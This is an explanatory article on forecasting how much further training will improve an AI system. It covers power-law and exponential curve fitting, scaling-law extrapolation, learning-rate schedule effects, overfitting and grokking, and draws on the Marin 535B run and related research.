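# Forecasting how much further training will improve an AI system

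## What is being forecast and how progress in training is measured

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it over many small steps, and its performance usually improves quickly at first and more slowly later. Forecasting the gain from further training means estimating, partway through, how much better the system will be after a stated amount of additional training. Developers use these forecasts to decide which training runs to fund. Evaluators and regulators use them because developers may train a system further after it has been tested.

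A training run can be a large expense for a company. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained the base of its model Trinity-Large-Thinking on 2,048 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) for 33 days. This cost roughly $20 million, about half of all the venture capital the company had raised, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Near the end of the first week, the run was one fifth done. If costs grew evenly, about $16 million remained to be spent, and anyone deciding whether to continue would have had to rely on the run's settings and the first fifth of its training curve.

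People can look at the same training curve and disagree about where it is heading. The team at Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, reports that the error spiked far more often in the first 70,000 or so steps of a 32-billion-parameter run than it had in earlier runs. Some outsiders told the team the run was doomed, others hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this situation into a test by showing forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real runs and asking them to predict the rest.

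### What "more training" can mean

A forecast of how much further training will improve an AI system can refer to three different things, and a good forecast of one can be useless for the others. Marin's largest training run, for a model with 535 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), involves all three.

In the simplest case, further training means continuing the same run. The developer has already chosen the data and settings, and only the amount of training grows. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A forecast made one-fifth of the way through, at 3.6 trillion tokens, would have had to predict the effect of the remaining 14.4 trillion. Conditions can still change within a run, though. During this one, the team changed the data mixture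 and lengthened the texts the model processes at once.

More training can also mean training a larger model, or training a new model on more data. In both cases the developer starts again from random parameters, keeping only what it has learned. Before launching its final run, Marin trained a model ladder, a series of small models of increasing size, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. The ladder used about 1% of the final run's compute, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). The team then extrapolated from the ladder using a scaling law, a fitted formula for estimating loss from quantities such as model size, data or compute.

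Finally, a developer can add a different kind of training stage, such as reinforcement learning. Marin planned such post-training from the start. A new stage usually has a new goal and a new measure of progress, so the earlier curve does not simply continue into it.

### How a training run works

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. In each training step the computer feeds it a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted, and works out for every parameter which small change would have reduced the error. That collection of directions is the gradient. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a little way along it:

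new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers rescale the gradient in various ways, but the loop is the same. Marin used 46.1 million tokens per step, for a total of about 390,000 steps. The team occasionally saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which anyone who has it can test later.

The learning rate normally changes during a run. Marin's rose during a warmup over the first 1% of training, then fell in a straight line to 5% of its peak. A fifth of the way through training, it was about 82% of its peak. A forecaster has to know this schedule. Zhao and colleagues point out that a flat curve during warmup need not mean that training has converged.

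Developers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Marin's model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for any one token, and at launch it was planned to train on 18.75 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 23 billion × 18.75 trillion, or 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 2.7 × 10^24 that Huxiu reported.

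A learning curve plots performance against experience, which can be measured in steps, tokens, compute or (for people) hours of practice. The choice of horizontal axis changes how close to finished a run looks. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the first fifth of the Marin run fills seven eighths of the width.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge, general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model grades them with a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. Post-training is everything after pretraining, mainly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In one question from the set that Zhao and colleagues assembled, the forecaster sees 86 of the 430 steps in a reinforcement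 learning run on mathematics problems and has to say whether the average reward will keep rising.

### Loss, perplexity and scores

Loss is the error that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In this example it is 4, equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among four tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

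*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models, all measured on company code kept out of training. These values correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct next token of about 37%, 40% and above 45%, respectively.

Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same test text with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could place its MAI-2 Base, at 0.819, beside OpenAI's models because it used the same text and tokenizer. He also reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress in between came from post-training. Even a perfect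 forecast of pretraining loss over those years would have missed most of that progress.

A benchmark score comes from a fixed set of tasks and is usually the percentage solved. Trinity-Large-Thinking, for example, scored 76.3 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A percentage score has a known maximum of 100, but the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. Some benchmarks, including the one Marin uses for its forecasts, report a loss instead of a percentage.

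### Three curve shapes

Learning curves are older than computers. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published diagrams of his results in memorising nonsense syllables against the number of trials. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aircraft fell by about 20% with every doubling of the number built, which is a power law, and psychologists later fitted power laws to human practice as well. Machine learning researchers adopted the same kind of plot, with training examples or passes through the data on the horizontal axis. In 2015 Domhan and colleagues fitted mixtures of standard curves to the start of a training run so that they could stop poor runs early. In *LC-PFN*, Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues trained a network on ten million artificial curves to make the same kind of forecast in milliseconds instead of about a minute.

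Most forecasts use one of the shapes below. In the formulas, x is the amount of training, c is the ceiling (the level the curve approaches with unlimited training), and a sets the initial distance from the ceiling. Because loss falls with training, its ceiling is the lowest value.

| Shape | Formula | What the rate means |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (for a loss) | L(x) = c + a·x^(−b) | Each doubling of x multiplies the distance to the ceiling by 2^(−b) |
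| Exponential (for a loss) | L(x) = c + a·e^(−kx) | Each further unit of x multiplies the distance to the ceiling by e^(−k) |
| Sigmoid (for a score) | P(x) = c / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))) | k is the steepness around the midpoint m, where the score is half of c |

In a sigmoid, x is often the logarithm of compute. An inverse power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes this line as the signature of most scaling laws. If the ceiling is above zero, the line is straight only after the forecaster subtracts the ceiling, which requires knowing or guessing its value.

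An example with invented numbers shows how much the forecast depends on the guess. Suppose a run of 100 units has a loss of 4.00 nats at unit 5, 3.50 at unit 10 and 3.15 at unit 20. A power law with a ceiling of 2.33 passes exactly through all three points and ends the run at 2.69. An exponential with a ceiling of 3.05 also fits them exactly, but it has almost reached its ceiling by the end of the run. The remaining gain, meaning the improvement still to come by a stated later amount of training, is 0.46 nats on the first curve and 0.10 on the second. Another measurement at unit 15 would do little to show which curve is right, because the curves differ there by less than 0.02 nats, which the noise in a real log can easily hide.

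Sigmoids can be worse, because early scores determine only how fast the curve is rising at that stage, and the ceiling comes almost entirely from the forecaster's assumptions. Suppose a model's success rate is about 2% at the start of a training run, 4% after a tenth of the run and 7.5% after a fifth. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% fits these scores and reaches 95% by the end of the run. Another with a ceiling of 30% fits them to within about a tenth of a percentage point and ends at 30%.

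### Gaps between checkpoints, models and people

Forecasters often have only two levels of performance to compare, rather than a full curve. How useful the gap between them is for a forecast depends on what else differs besides the amount of training.

Progress in training is clearest when comparing two checkpoints of one run. They are the same model at two times, and the log records exactly how much training separates them, though the learning rate or data mixture may also have changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 0.08 nats on OpenAI's code, but because they are separate models, the gap does not show how much another month of training would have improved GPT-3.5.

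Comparisons of human novices and experts usually involve different people, so part of the gap between them may be a selection effect. Suppose half the newcomers to a field score 40 on a test and half score 60, for an average of 50. If everyone in the weaker half leaves and nobody improves, the veterans average 60, which is 10 points above the novices. There is also the question of whether people improve with practice the way a model improves with gradient descent.

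### What a usable forecast has to specify

A forecast can be proved wrong only if it names its measure and the amount of further training, which "It will get a lot better" does not. The Marin project publicly named both. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) refers to a predicted score at the end of pretraining on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text. The prediction was based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena, the non-profit behind the project, called it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run, so strictly speaking it was a forecast for a recipe that the team expected to change.

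A forecast's error also needs to be compared with a baseline. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that an earlier Marin model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of its preregistered loss. That result may well be excellent, but an error can be a small percentage of the loss even when the forecast is poor. Suppose the invented run above ends at 2.80. The last-value forecast, which assumes that nothing will change after the final observation, gives 3.15. Its error is only 12.5% of the loss, yet it predicts none of the remaining improvement. The skill score corrects for this by dividing a forecast's error by the error of the last-value forecast and subtracting the result from one. A score of 0 is no better than that baseline, and 1 is perfect. On the final value, the power law would score 0.69 and the exponential 0.29.

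To show how uncertain a forecast is, Zhao and colleagues require three numbers for every future point: a middle estimate, a value the result should fall below only one time in ten, and a value it should exceed only one time in ten. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) gave a 90% interval for the large Marin run when it was 3.84% complete, using four of the smaller runs and five measurements from the large run itself. Their average error on the next 14 checkpoints was 0.0216, against 0.0576 for Marin's official scaling law, which came without an interval. Without the five measurements, their error was 0.0788, worse than the official law's, so the gain came from seeing the start of the run. All 14 results fell inside the interval. This is weaker evidence of the interval's reliability than it looks, because forecasts for neighbouring checkpoints of one run tend to miss in the same direction,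 and the last of the 14 came at only 14.61% of training.

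## Extrapolating a run from its own early curve

The way to forecast the rest of a training run that takes the least compute is to fit a formula to the measurements so far and calculate its value at a later step. This needs no other runs, and a laptop can do it in seconds. The early measurements usually predict the next part of the curve fairly well, but the level at which it will flatten out remains very uncertain.

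### Choosing points and fitting curves

Readings in a training log are noisy because every batch of text is different, so forecasters average neighbouring readings before fitting a curve. Zhao and colleagues split the first 20% of a run into ten windows, each 2% of the planned length, and fit the curve to the ten averages. Half of the windows fall between 10% and 20% of the run, so this single doubling of training has the most influence on the fit.

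The next step is to discard the unstable start. Loss drops steeply while the learning rate is still warming up, and including those readings makes a fitted formula match the later ones less well. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, left out the first billion tokens when they fitted power laws to their loss curves. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) uses only checkpoints from after the warmup, up to step 20,000 or 32,000, to choose a warmup length for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. A law fitted to just three short runs gave better warmup lengths, on average, than the baselines common in practice.

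Discarding readings can leave too few to measure how fast the improvement is shrinking. To measure this, a forecaster has to compare at least two successive stretches of training, ideally two doublings. If warmup takes up the first 10% of a run and only the first 20% is visible, just one doubling is left. The forecaster can compare shorter stretches, but the improvement within each is smaller and noise hides more of it.

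The forecaster then fits several families of curve. Zhao and colleagues use a power law, an exponential and a log-linear curve, a + b·ln x, which has no ceiling. They fit each by least squares, choosing the parameters that give the smallest sum of squared errors. For the power law, they start the search from four different exponents and keep the best result, because a single search can get stuck on a poor one.

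They combine the three forecasts by weighting each curve according to its AIC (Akaike information criterion), which adds a penalty for every parameter to a measure of the fitting error. A curve whose AIC is Δ above the lowest gets a weight proportional to e^(−Δ/2). With ten points and equal numbers of parameters, a curve whose squared error is 20% larger than the best curve's gets 0.40 times as much weight. If every fit fails, they use the last-value forecast.

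These weights depend only on how well each curve matches the observed part, so two curves that match it equally well get equal weight.

### The doubling rule

For a power law, there is a quick way to calculate how much improvement is left. Each doubling of training multiplies the distance to the ceiling by the same factor, r = 2^(−b), where b is the power law's exponent, so a doubling that starts from a distance G improves the loss by (1 − r)G. The following doubling starts from a distance of rG and improves the loss by (1 − r)rG. Each improvement is therefore r times the one before. If the last observed doubling improved the loss by d, the improvements still to come add up to

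remaining gain = d·r + d·r² + d·r³ + … = d × r/(1 − r)

The forecaster estimates r by dividing the last improvement by the one before it. The remaining gain is the last improvement multiplied by r/(1 − r), which is 1 when r is 0.5, 3 when r is 0.75, 9 when r is 0.9 and 19 when r is 0.95. Curves that flatten slowly are the hardest to forecast, because a small error in r becomes a large error in the remaining gain. Zhao and colleagues allow exponents as low as 0.01, which corresponds to an r of 0.993 and a remaining gain of about 144 times the last improvement. A log-linear curve is the limiting case in which r equals 1 and the improvements never shrink.

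### A three-point example

Suppose a run has losses of 3.60, 3.20 and 2.90 nats at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps. The two doublings reduced the loss by 0.40 and 0.30, so r is 0.75 and the remaining gain is 0.30 × 3, or 0.90. This puts the ceiling at 2.00. As in the earlier example, an exponential also fits the points exactly, but with a ceiling of 2.80. The distances to that ceiling are 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, halving every thousand steps.

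| | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Formula (x in thousands of steps) | 2.00 + 1.60·x^(−0.415) | 2.80 + 1.60·e^(−0.693x) |
| Loss at 8,000 steps | 2.68 | 2.81 |
| Loss at 16,000 steps | 2.51 | 2.80 |
| Ceiling | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Remaining gain after 4,000 steps, with unlimited training | 0.90 | 0.10 |

One more doubling would probably show which curve fits better, since they are 0.13 nats apart at 8,000 steps. Until then, averaging them with equal weights gives a remaining gain of 0.50, a compromise between two assumptions that matches neither curve.

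Noise is a problem even for a forecaster who is certain that the curve is a power law. If the third reading is 2.88 instead of 2.90, r becomes 0.80 and the ceiling falls to 1.60. If it is 2.92, r becomes 0.70 and the ceiling rises to about 2.27. A difference of 0.04 nats in one reading therefore moves the ceiling by 0.67, but it moves the forecast for 8,000 steps only from 2.62 to 2.72.

The same two changes move the exponential's ceiling only from 2.76 to 2.84. The ceiling stays near the last reading because the formula allows almost no later improvement, so its stability is not evidence that the exponential is right.

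A run that follows a power law also takes many steps to approach its ceiling. If r is 0.75, each doubling covers a quarter of the remaining distance, so covering 90% of it takes eight doublings, or about a million steps. The ceiling is of little use to a team that plans to stop at 16,000 steps and needs to know whether the loss will fall by 0.39 or 0.10 by then. Short extrapolations are also steadier than estimates of the ceiling.

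### Mixing many families of curve

In *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter presented an early way to express this uncertainty without picking one formula. They were searching for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. A search can take hundreds of runs, most of which turn out badly.

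One method models a network's accuracy as a weighted sum of 11 formulas for rising, flattening curves, plus random noise. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits combinations of the sum's weights and the formulas' parameters in proportion to their probability, given the accuracies so far. Each combination visited gives one possible future curve. The average of these curves is the forecast, and their spread is the uncertainty.

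Their first version allowed any combination, and some of the resulting curves eventually fell. They therefore added a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that all weights are positive and that accuracy is higher at the end of the run than at the start. With positive weights, the sum flattens only when every component has flattened. The prior rules out absurd forecasts, but it also partly builds in the expectation of further improvement.

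Domhan and colleagues could tolerate this because they didn't need to predict the ceiling. Every 30 epochs (passes through the training data), their program calculated the probability that the run would beat the best earlier run by its planned end, and stopped the run if this was below 5%. If a run is clearly bad, stopping it can be right even when the forecast is some way off. In one search for networks that recognise small images, the average time fell from 40 hours to 18, and across their experiments the searches ran roughly twice as fast.

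### A network trained on artificial curves

MCMC has to start a new random walk for every curve, but LC-PFN moves that work into a single training phase. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues kept the weighted sum but cut the 11 formulas to three: a power law, a stretched exponential and a curve that flattens with the logarithm of time.

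They generated artificial curves by drawing random weights, parameters and noise levels, and kept only those that stayed between 0 and 1 and ended higher than they started. They cut each curve at a random point and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the hidden part. For each hidden point, the transformer gave a probability to each of 1,000 intervals, and training penalised it by −log p, where p is the probability density it gave to the true value.

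The network keeps this penalty lowest over millions of curves by giving the probabilities obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the prior and the observed points. The trained network therefore approximates the answer that MCMC would reach with the same prior. Training the largest version took about eight hours on one GPU and only has to be done once.

The prior is now in the network's parameters, where it is easy to overlook. Before filtering, the artificial power laws have a median exponent of 1, which means an r of 0.5 and a remaining gain equal to the last doubling's improvement. The exponents vary widely, so the training set also includes much slower curves, but if a run's early curve is short and noisy, the network's forecast will lean towards the curves that were common in training.

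LC-PFN takes scores between 0 and 1 over at most 100 epochs, so Zhao and colleagues adapt it to language models by treating each percent of the run as one epoch and converting the falling loss into a rising score. They use the highest and lowest losses seen so far as the expected range, and the conversion compresses values outside it. If the loss keeps falling, all later values will be outside that range. They note this mismatch, but LC-PFN was still the most accurate of the curve fitters they compared on loss curves.

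Curve shapes missing from the prior cause bigger problems. Adriaensen and colleagues tested LC-PFN as a stopping rule on 53 tasks from four collections of real learning curves, and it saved time on most of them. On all three tasks from one collection, NAS-Bench-201, it did worse than letting every run finish. Progress on those curves slows and then speeds up again, and they suspect LC-PFN failed because no artificial curve in its training set had that shape. Simpler rules, such as stopping after several epochs without improvement, also failed on these tasks.

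### Learning the shape from earlier runs

A developer who has many finished runs can replace the artificial curves with real ones. Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search Using Performance Prediction*, trained ordinary regression models on 100 finished runs. The inputs were the accuracies so far, the changes between successive accuracies, the changes in those changes, and the network's size and hyperparameters. The two sets of changes contain much the same information as d and r in the doubling rule. The regression learns from the finished runs how a curve usually continues, so nobody has to choose a formula.

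Baker and colleagues also compared how well different inputs predicted final accuracy when a quarter of the curve was visible. For one set of image-recognition networks, the early curve alone accounted for 94% of the variation in final accuracy, compared with 27% for the network's size and 13% for its hyperparameters. For a set of much deeper networks, size alone accounted for 84% and the early curve for 87%. The early curve can therefore be nearly redundant when a network's design largely determines its final accuracy.

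These percentages measure how well the method distinguishes good runs from bad ones in a varied set. A high percentage does not guarantee an accurate forecast of one run's remaining gain, because runs that differ widely at the end often differ widely early on too.

*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) also learns from past curves but produces a probability distribution over whole future curves. On a collection of small networks trained on tabular data, it did better than power laws, LC-PFN and the last-value forecast, especially when little of the curve was visible. Past runs should help most at that stage, because the new run has little data of its own.

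A forecaster who has related curves from several model sizes can predict a new run without seeing its early curve. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, modeled each curve as a shared curve plus its own deviation. Their method can use at most 30 curves to predict the whole curve of a larger model that nobody has trained yet.

Forecasts can also use the parameters saved in checkpoints. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) compares predictors that use a network's parameters with one that uses only its learning curve. For a set of vision transformers, a summary of the parameters added little reliable information about final accuracy. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) notes that simple predictors based on early values can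 compete with learned ones at some compute budgets.

### When loss curves of different sizes coincide

A larger model has a different loss at every step, but under the right conditions its curve has the same shape as a smaller model's. Qiu and colleagues showed this with transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters, which they trained on generated images and on chess games. Each model trained for the length that gives the lowest loss for its compute. They then plotted every curve against x, the completed fraction of the run, and rescaled the loss:

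ℓ(x) = (loss at x − ceiling) / (final loss − ceiling)

The ceiling here is the loss that the whole family of models approaches as both model size and training grow. Every rescaled curve ends at 1, and the curves also coincided almost exactly before that point, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse. With a learning rate that falls to zero, the curves for different model sizes differed less, for much of the run, than two runs of the same model differ by chance.

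A short derivation explains the simplest case, in which the learning rate stays constant. Suppose that a model with p parameters has, after t tokens, a loss of

L(t, p) = ceiling + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

in suitable units. For a fixed amount of compute, this is lowest when μ·t^(−μ) = ν·p^(−ν), so at the end of training the two terms always stand in the same ratio, s = ν/μ. Putting this into the formula for ℓ gives

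ℓ(x) = (s·x^(−μ) + 1) / (s + 1)

The model size p has cancelled out, so all sizes share one curve. If the developer doesn't use the best training length, p no longer cancels. Qiu and colleagues tried this with the chess models by making training length grow too quickly with model size. The final losses got only slightly worse, but the rescaled curves clearly separated.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same agreement in language models from about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The runs had to have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same timescale for AdamW, a widely used optimizer. The timescale is roughly the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates. It equals the batch size divided by the product of learning rate, weight decay (a setting that keeps shrinking the parameters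 slightly) and total training tokens.

Qiu and colleagues got the best match by subtracting the ceiling, while Bergsma and colleagues got it by dividing each curve by its final loss, without subtracting anything. This difference is unresolved. If dividing alone holds up, forecasters won't need to estimate a ceiling.

Bergsma and colleagues forecast an unfinished run's final loss by choosing the value that, when the run's losses are divided by it, best aligns the stretch from 25% to 50% of the run with the same stretch of a finished small run, whose losses are divided by its own final loss. Suppose the small run's loss at 30% was 1.15 times its final loss, and the large run's loss at 30% is 2.30. The large run should then end at 2.30/1.15, or 2.00, for a remaining gain of 0.30. This method uses only the current level of the large run's loss and takes the entire shape of the remaining curve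 from the small run, assuming that the two match.

When no finished run has the same settings, researchers have used a formula fitted to many runs of a 111-million-parameter model. It closely matched the curves of a 3.3-billion-parameter model that took 1,000 times as much compute to train. They also used it to choose the weight decay for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At 30% of the way through training, the formula identified a value very close to the best one, whereas picking the run that was ahead at that point did not.

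The comparison can also show that the assumption no longer holds. In one run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the rescaled curve began to drift from the reference about 60% of the way through, but the training loss did not visibly rise until after 90%. The cause was a numerical error in the software, which first appeared when the team restarted the job on a different allocation of machines. In the runs with the most tokens per parameter, the larger models drifted because their loss on the training data improved more than the shared curve implied, while their loss on held-out text continued as expected.

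### Whether an early slope predicts the plateau

People often expect a learning curve that is still climbing steeply to end up high. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) studied this with chest X-ray classifiers in *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?* Their curves plot performance against the number of labelled X-rays that show a disease, from 5 to 1,000, with five normal images added for each. They covered 21 conditions and four pretrained image encoders, training only a final layer on top of each unchanged encoder and repeating every combination ten times.

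Their score was ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. To each curve they fitted

ROC-AUC(n) = α − β/n^γ

where n is the number of diseased cases and α is the ceiling, which they restricted to values between 0.8 and 1.0. The slope of this curve is βγ/n^(γ+1). They report that the slope at a small number of cases correlates strongly with the score measured on all available cases, and conclude that about 50 labelled cases are enough to forecast the plateau. The text discusses the slope at 50 cases, though the plot shows it at five.

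The result is only partly independent of the power law. The final scores are real measurements, so the correlation is not circular. But the slope is calculated from the fitted curve, using the same parameters as the ceiling. After n cases, the distance to the ceiling equals n × slope/γ, where γ is the rate at which the power law flattens. Suppose a classifier scores 0.80 at 50 cases and the slope there is 0.001 per case. The ceiling is 0.85 if γ is 1, and 1.00 if γ is 0.25. The slope alone therefore does not determine the remaining gain.

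The correlation is also measured across very different tasks. A classifier that has a good encoder and detects an easily visible condition may both learn quickly and reach a high final score, and its score at 50 cases might predict the final score as well as the slope does. Nechaev and colleagues do not compare their method with the last-value forecast, so the strength of the correlation does not show how much the slope improves the prediction.

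They also ran a more direct test, extrapolating the fitted curves and comparing the results with the measured final scores. The average error fell quickly until the fit included 50 to 100 cases, then levelled off. This is better evidence than the correlation, but it has no baseline either, and the error of a last-value forecast would also shrink as more cases were added.

The limits on the ceiling also matter, because the formula requires every curve to rise to at least 0.8 eventually. With the weakest encoder, the score on all available data was below 0.8 for 17 of the 21 conditions. The formula can fit a low, flat curve only by making the rise extremely slow, which is probably one reason why the estimated number of cases needed to reach 0.90 was above a million, or infinite, for 16 conditions.

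Other forecasts may have been too optimistic. For collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) with the strongest encoder, the early fit predicted that 67 cases would be enough to reach 0.90, but the classifier reached only 0.81 on all the available data. The paper does not state how many cases that data included. If it was more than 67, which seems likely for such a common finding, the forecast was far too optimistic.

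Forecasters in medicine have for years used inverse power laws to extrapolate from small pilot studies. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review of methods, reports that the accuracy of these forecasts varies and that it improves when researchers add similar data from outside the pilot. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) shows how large that improvement can be and includes the baseline missing from the X-ray study. The task was to use pilots of 30 people to forecast how accurately a model would predict patients' outcomes from their gene activity in the full study.

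Across 64 tasks with five pilots each, using the pilot's own accuracy as the forecast gave an average error of 0.274. An inverse power law fitted by least squares gave 0.260, a skill score of 0.05. Adding a prior learned from earlier studies reduced the error to 0.180 (skill score 0.34) with a separate prior for each type of task, and to 0.205 (skill score 0.25) with a single prior for all types. Fitting the pilot's curve alone was hardly better than assuming no change, and most of the skill came from knowing how similar curves had continued.

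## Why a curve can change shape after the observed part

The methods described so far assume that the rest of a run will follow the pattern of its beginning or of earlier runs, but often it doesn't. Some changes in the pattern are planned, and a forecaster can allow for them by reading the run's settings. Others depend on what the network learns, and a forecaster can't tell from the settings when they will happen.

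### Changes in the plan

Most planned changes in the curve's shape come from the learning rate. Warmup can make the curve flat at the start, and the main later change is the drop in loss when the developer lowers the learning rate. In a common schedule called warmup-stable-decay, the rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only in the last 10% to 20%, so the first fifth of the curve does not include this drop.

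Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare the loss surface to a slide. Training moves the model down the slide, while large steps also throw it from side to side against the walls. Smaller steps reduce the swinging, which lowers the loss further. Their formula for the loss after s steps has a term for each movement:

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. S₂ measures how far the learning rate has fallen and how long ago:

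S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s, where m_i = λ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i. Tissue and colleagues set λ to 0.999, so each cut in the learning rate keeps lowering the loss for a few thousand steps. They added this delay because the loss in their experiments changed direction later than the learning rate did. The formula takes the full list of learning rates as input, including future ones, and the forecaster fits L₀, A, α and C.

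They fitted it to two 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant learning rate and one with a gradually declining rate, and got L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411. With these values, it predicted the loss in 60,000-step runs on four other schedules with an average error of about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 nats.

These constants show how much a planned decay can matter. Suppose a run has 60,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, and the developer either keeps that rate to the end or lowers it in a straight line to zero over the last 6,000 steps. The formula gives these losses:

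| Step | Constant learning rate | Decay over the last 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 2.893 | 2.893 |
| 54,000 | 2.744 | 2.744 |
| 60,000 | 2.737 | 2.672 |

A forecaster who fits a perfect power law to the first 12,000 steps expects a remaining gain of 0.156 nats. The learning-rate decay raises that gain to 0.221 nats, so the forecast misses about 30% of the total. More readings from before the decay wouldn't help, because S₂ is zero until the decay begins, so those readings contain no information about C. The forecaster has to take C from another run in which the learning rate fell.

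*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) models the effect of each learning-rate cut as building up more slowly, along a power law. Its formula has seven fitted constants and needs two or three finished runs to fit. On schedules that neither formula had been fitted to, its average error for a 400-million-parameter model was 0.0053 nats, compared with 0.0071 for the formula from Tissue and colleagues.

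Luo and colleagues also warn against applying a law fitted to the final losses of finished runs to the middle of a run. A model's learning rate hasn't fully decayed halfway through a run, so its loss is higher than that of a shorter run that finished after the same number of steps. An evaluator who tests a mid-run checkpoint can underestimate the training recipe for the same reason.

Developers sometimes raise the learning rate again to continue training a finished model. S₂ then shrinks, and the loss rises before it falls. Someone who saw only the first few hundred steps of this stage might conclude that further training was making the model worse.

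The code can contain other delayed changes. Zhao and colleagues trained a set of runs in which a code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. In pairs of runs that differed in this change, the run that was ahead at that point finished ahead 46% of the time. The language models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each ordered all 36 pairs correctly when given a description of the change.

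### Repeated data

The training plan also sets the number of passes through the data, but the effect of repeated passes is harder to calculate. While every step uses new text, the training loss also estimates the loss on unseen text, and Luo and colleagues assume this throughout. Once examples repeat, the model can lower its training loss by memorising them. Its loss on held-out text may then stop improving or rise, which is called overfitting.

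The first pass through the training data gives little evidence of how soon overfitting will begin. In one fine-tuning question from the set that Zhao and colleagues assembled, a seven-billion-parameter model trains for three passes, and the forecaster sees the first 20% of the run. That part covers 0.6 of a pass, so every example in it is new, but two thirds of the full run uses repeated examples. A smooth early curve could therefore be followed by either further improvement or overfitting.

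Repeating training data does not always do visible harm. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five language models of 124 million parameters each on 33 billion tokens, more than six passes over a dataset of 5.1 billion. They describe the overall loss as falling smoothly.

### Grokking and double descent

On very small datasets, a network can overfit badly and then recover. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a transformer of about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96. They trained it on half the equations and tested it on the other half. It was nearly perfect on the training equations within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the test equations until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to become nearly perfect on them.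 They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

In the same experiment, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. The rise lasted from about step 100 to about step 100,000. A rule that stops training when the test loss gets worse would have ended this run long before the network generalised. Power and colleagues mention earlier reports of double descent but say practitioners consider it unusual.

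In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network during the flat stretch. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The trained network turns each number into angles and adds the angles, using five frequencies. To track how this method developed, they took copies of the network saved during training, removed everything but those frequencies from the output and measured the resulting loss.

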